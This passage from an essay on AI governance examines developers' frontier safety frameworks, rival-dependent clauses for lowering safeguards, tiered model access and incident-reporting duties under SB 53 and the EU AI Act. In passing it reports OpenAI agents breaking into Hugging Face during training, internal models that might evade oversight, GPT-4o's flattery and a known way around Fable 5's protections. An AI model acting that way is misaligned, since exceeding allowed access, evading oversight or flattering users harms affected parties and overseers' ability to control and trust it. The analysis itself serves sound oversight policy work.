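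Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. Under the broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

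The other five companies introduced their versions between February and April 2025, four of them in February. This clustering may only reflect a shared deadline.

Anthropic and OpenAI make similar arguments that strict safeguards on one model do less to protect the world if another dangerous model is already available without safeguards. This argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who can get help from an unguarded model has little need to defeat the safeguards on another.

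Williams and colleagues doubt that the argument always holds, even for misuse. The criminal may not know which model is unguarded, or may find that model hard to use. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either alone.

The argument mostly fails for accidents. Suppose two companies each have 100 million users, and a safeguard cuts the rate of serious harm from ten users in a million to one in a million. With both safeguards, 200 people suffer serious harm. That number rises to 1,100 if one company drops its safeguard, and to 2,000 if the other follows. The second company adds 900 victims, as many as the first, so the harm its rival already does is no reason to treat its own as small.

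A developer may also misjudge its rival, because it has to estimate how dangerous the other model is and how good its safeguards are, often without seeing them. Williams and colleagues point out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't yet say for certain whether its own model had passed a threshold. Assessing a rival's model is harder, and a company that wants to save money has a reason to assume the worst about its rival's precautions.

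Small adjustments can also add up. If six companies in turn each accept a 5% rise in total risk, the total rises by 34%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer slows this rise but doesn't prevent it, because a careless rival can still lower the level that OpenAI has to beat. A company might still hesitate to use the clause. Williams and colleagues note that dropping a safeguard may increase the company's legal liability, since it could no longer argue that nobody had foreseen the risk.

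None of the frameworks lists fear of losing customers as a reason to lower safeguards, though safeguards take time and money. The clauses could still produce something like competitive herding. If one company's weak safeguards make it more acceptable for others to weaken theirs, several companies could do so at about the same time. Problems found by early users of one model would then give users of the others little warning.

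The rules have since changed. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed its broadest reference to other companies' conduct but kept a narrower one about security. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened a commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, bars the company from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and does not mention rivals in that rule. The *Preparedness Framework* remained in use alongside it, but by August OpenAI was planning to revise that framework too, according to TechSpot.

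OpenAI's actions that month suggest that competition doesn't always keep a developer from slowing down. It announced a pause in some of its model work only days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new safeguards also add about 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of training.

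However, a two-week pause is short compared with the 55 days an average company takes between flagship releases. A company may find a longer pause harder to sustain alone. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit, who thinks that if OpenAI keeps slowing down while its rivals don't, it risks being "replaced by Anthropic". He wants any pause to cover the whole industry. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a letter asking governments and companies to set the pace jointly, but the letter did not bind their employers.

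### Different access for different users

A developer can also preserve some warning time by limiting who gets its most dangerous capabilities. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes.

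When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, it explained that its safeguards would send questions on some topics to a less capable model rather than simply refuse them. Most users could therefore have a very capable assistant for ordinary work without getting the same help with a cyberattack.

This arrangement delays misuse much better than it reveals faults. Both versions came out on the same day, so a bank that uses Fable 5.2 can't learn first from the experience of organisations with Mythos 5.2. If the underlying model makes a subtle error in calculating loan repayments, the error may affect users of both versions at the same time. Tiers help to reveal such faults only if one group gets the model before the other.

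In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first Mythos model to a small group of organisations that used it to find weaknesses in important software. About two months later it released Fable 5 to the public, and in August it widened access to Mythos for security teams (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Competition therefore didn't rule out a first stage of about two months. That is many times longer than needed to reveal a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but it would have been too short to reveal Waymo's.

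The small first group also couldn't test everything the public would try. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 had to come back on 1 July with a new safeguard, which blocked a known way around its protections in over 99% of cases. Verified organisations have little reason to attack safeguards that their own version doesn't have. A group suited to testing the model's abilities may not test its restrictions well, so a developer may need a separate group to try to break those restrictions.

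### Duties to report serious incidents

Reporting laws can alert other developers to a problem that one developer has discovered, and they reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to admit a problem. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed in September 2025, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

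The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce this was due to begin a year later. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, as published in July 2025, sets deadlines for a first report according to the kind of harm:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report under the EU code |
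|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

All these deadlines are much shorter than the 55 days between an average company's flagship releases, so the authorities should usually receive a report before the next model is released. But the deadlines run only from when the developer learns of the incident, or of its model's part in it, so a reporting duty does not shorten the months in which a fault like Waymo's stays hidden.

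Many faults may also be too mild to meet formal thresholds for harm. The systemic risks that OpenAI's framework covers include single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that slightly worsens the judgement of millions of people might do more total harm without causing any incident of that size. The EU code has lower thresholds for reporting, and a single death can be enough, but somebody must still connect the death to the model.

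A report to the government doesn't immediately warn other users. California's law calls for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. At the early 2026 pace, an average company would release six or seven new flagship models in a year. A bank deciding whether to adopt a model would need to hear of a fault much sooner and know which model had it.

Another difficulty with limited releases is that the law may not fully cover systems that have no outside users. OpenAI applies its framework to its released models and, in some cases, to internal ones that might evade oversight. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor their most advanced models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. The change would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, before any customer had them.
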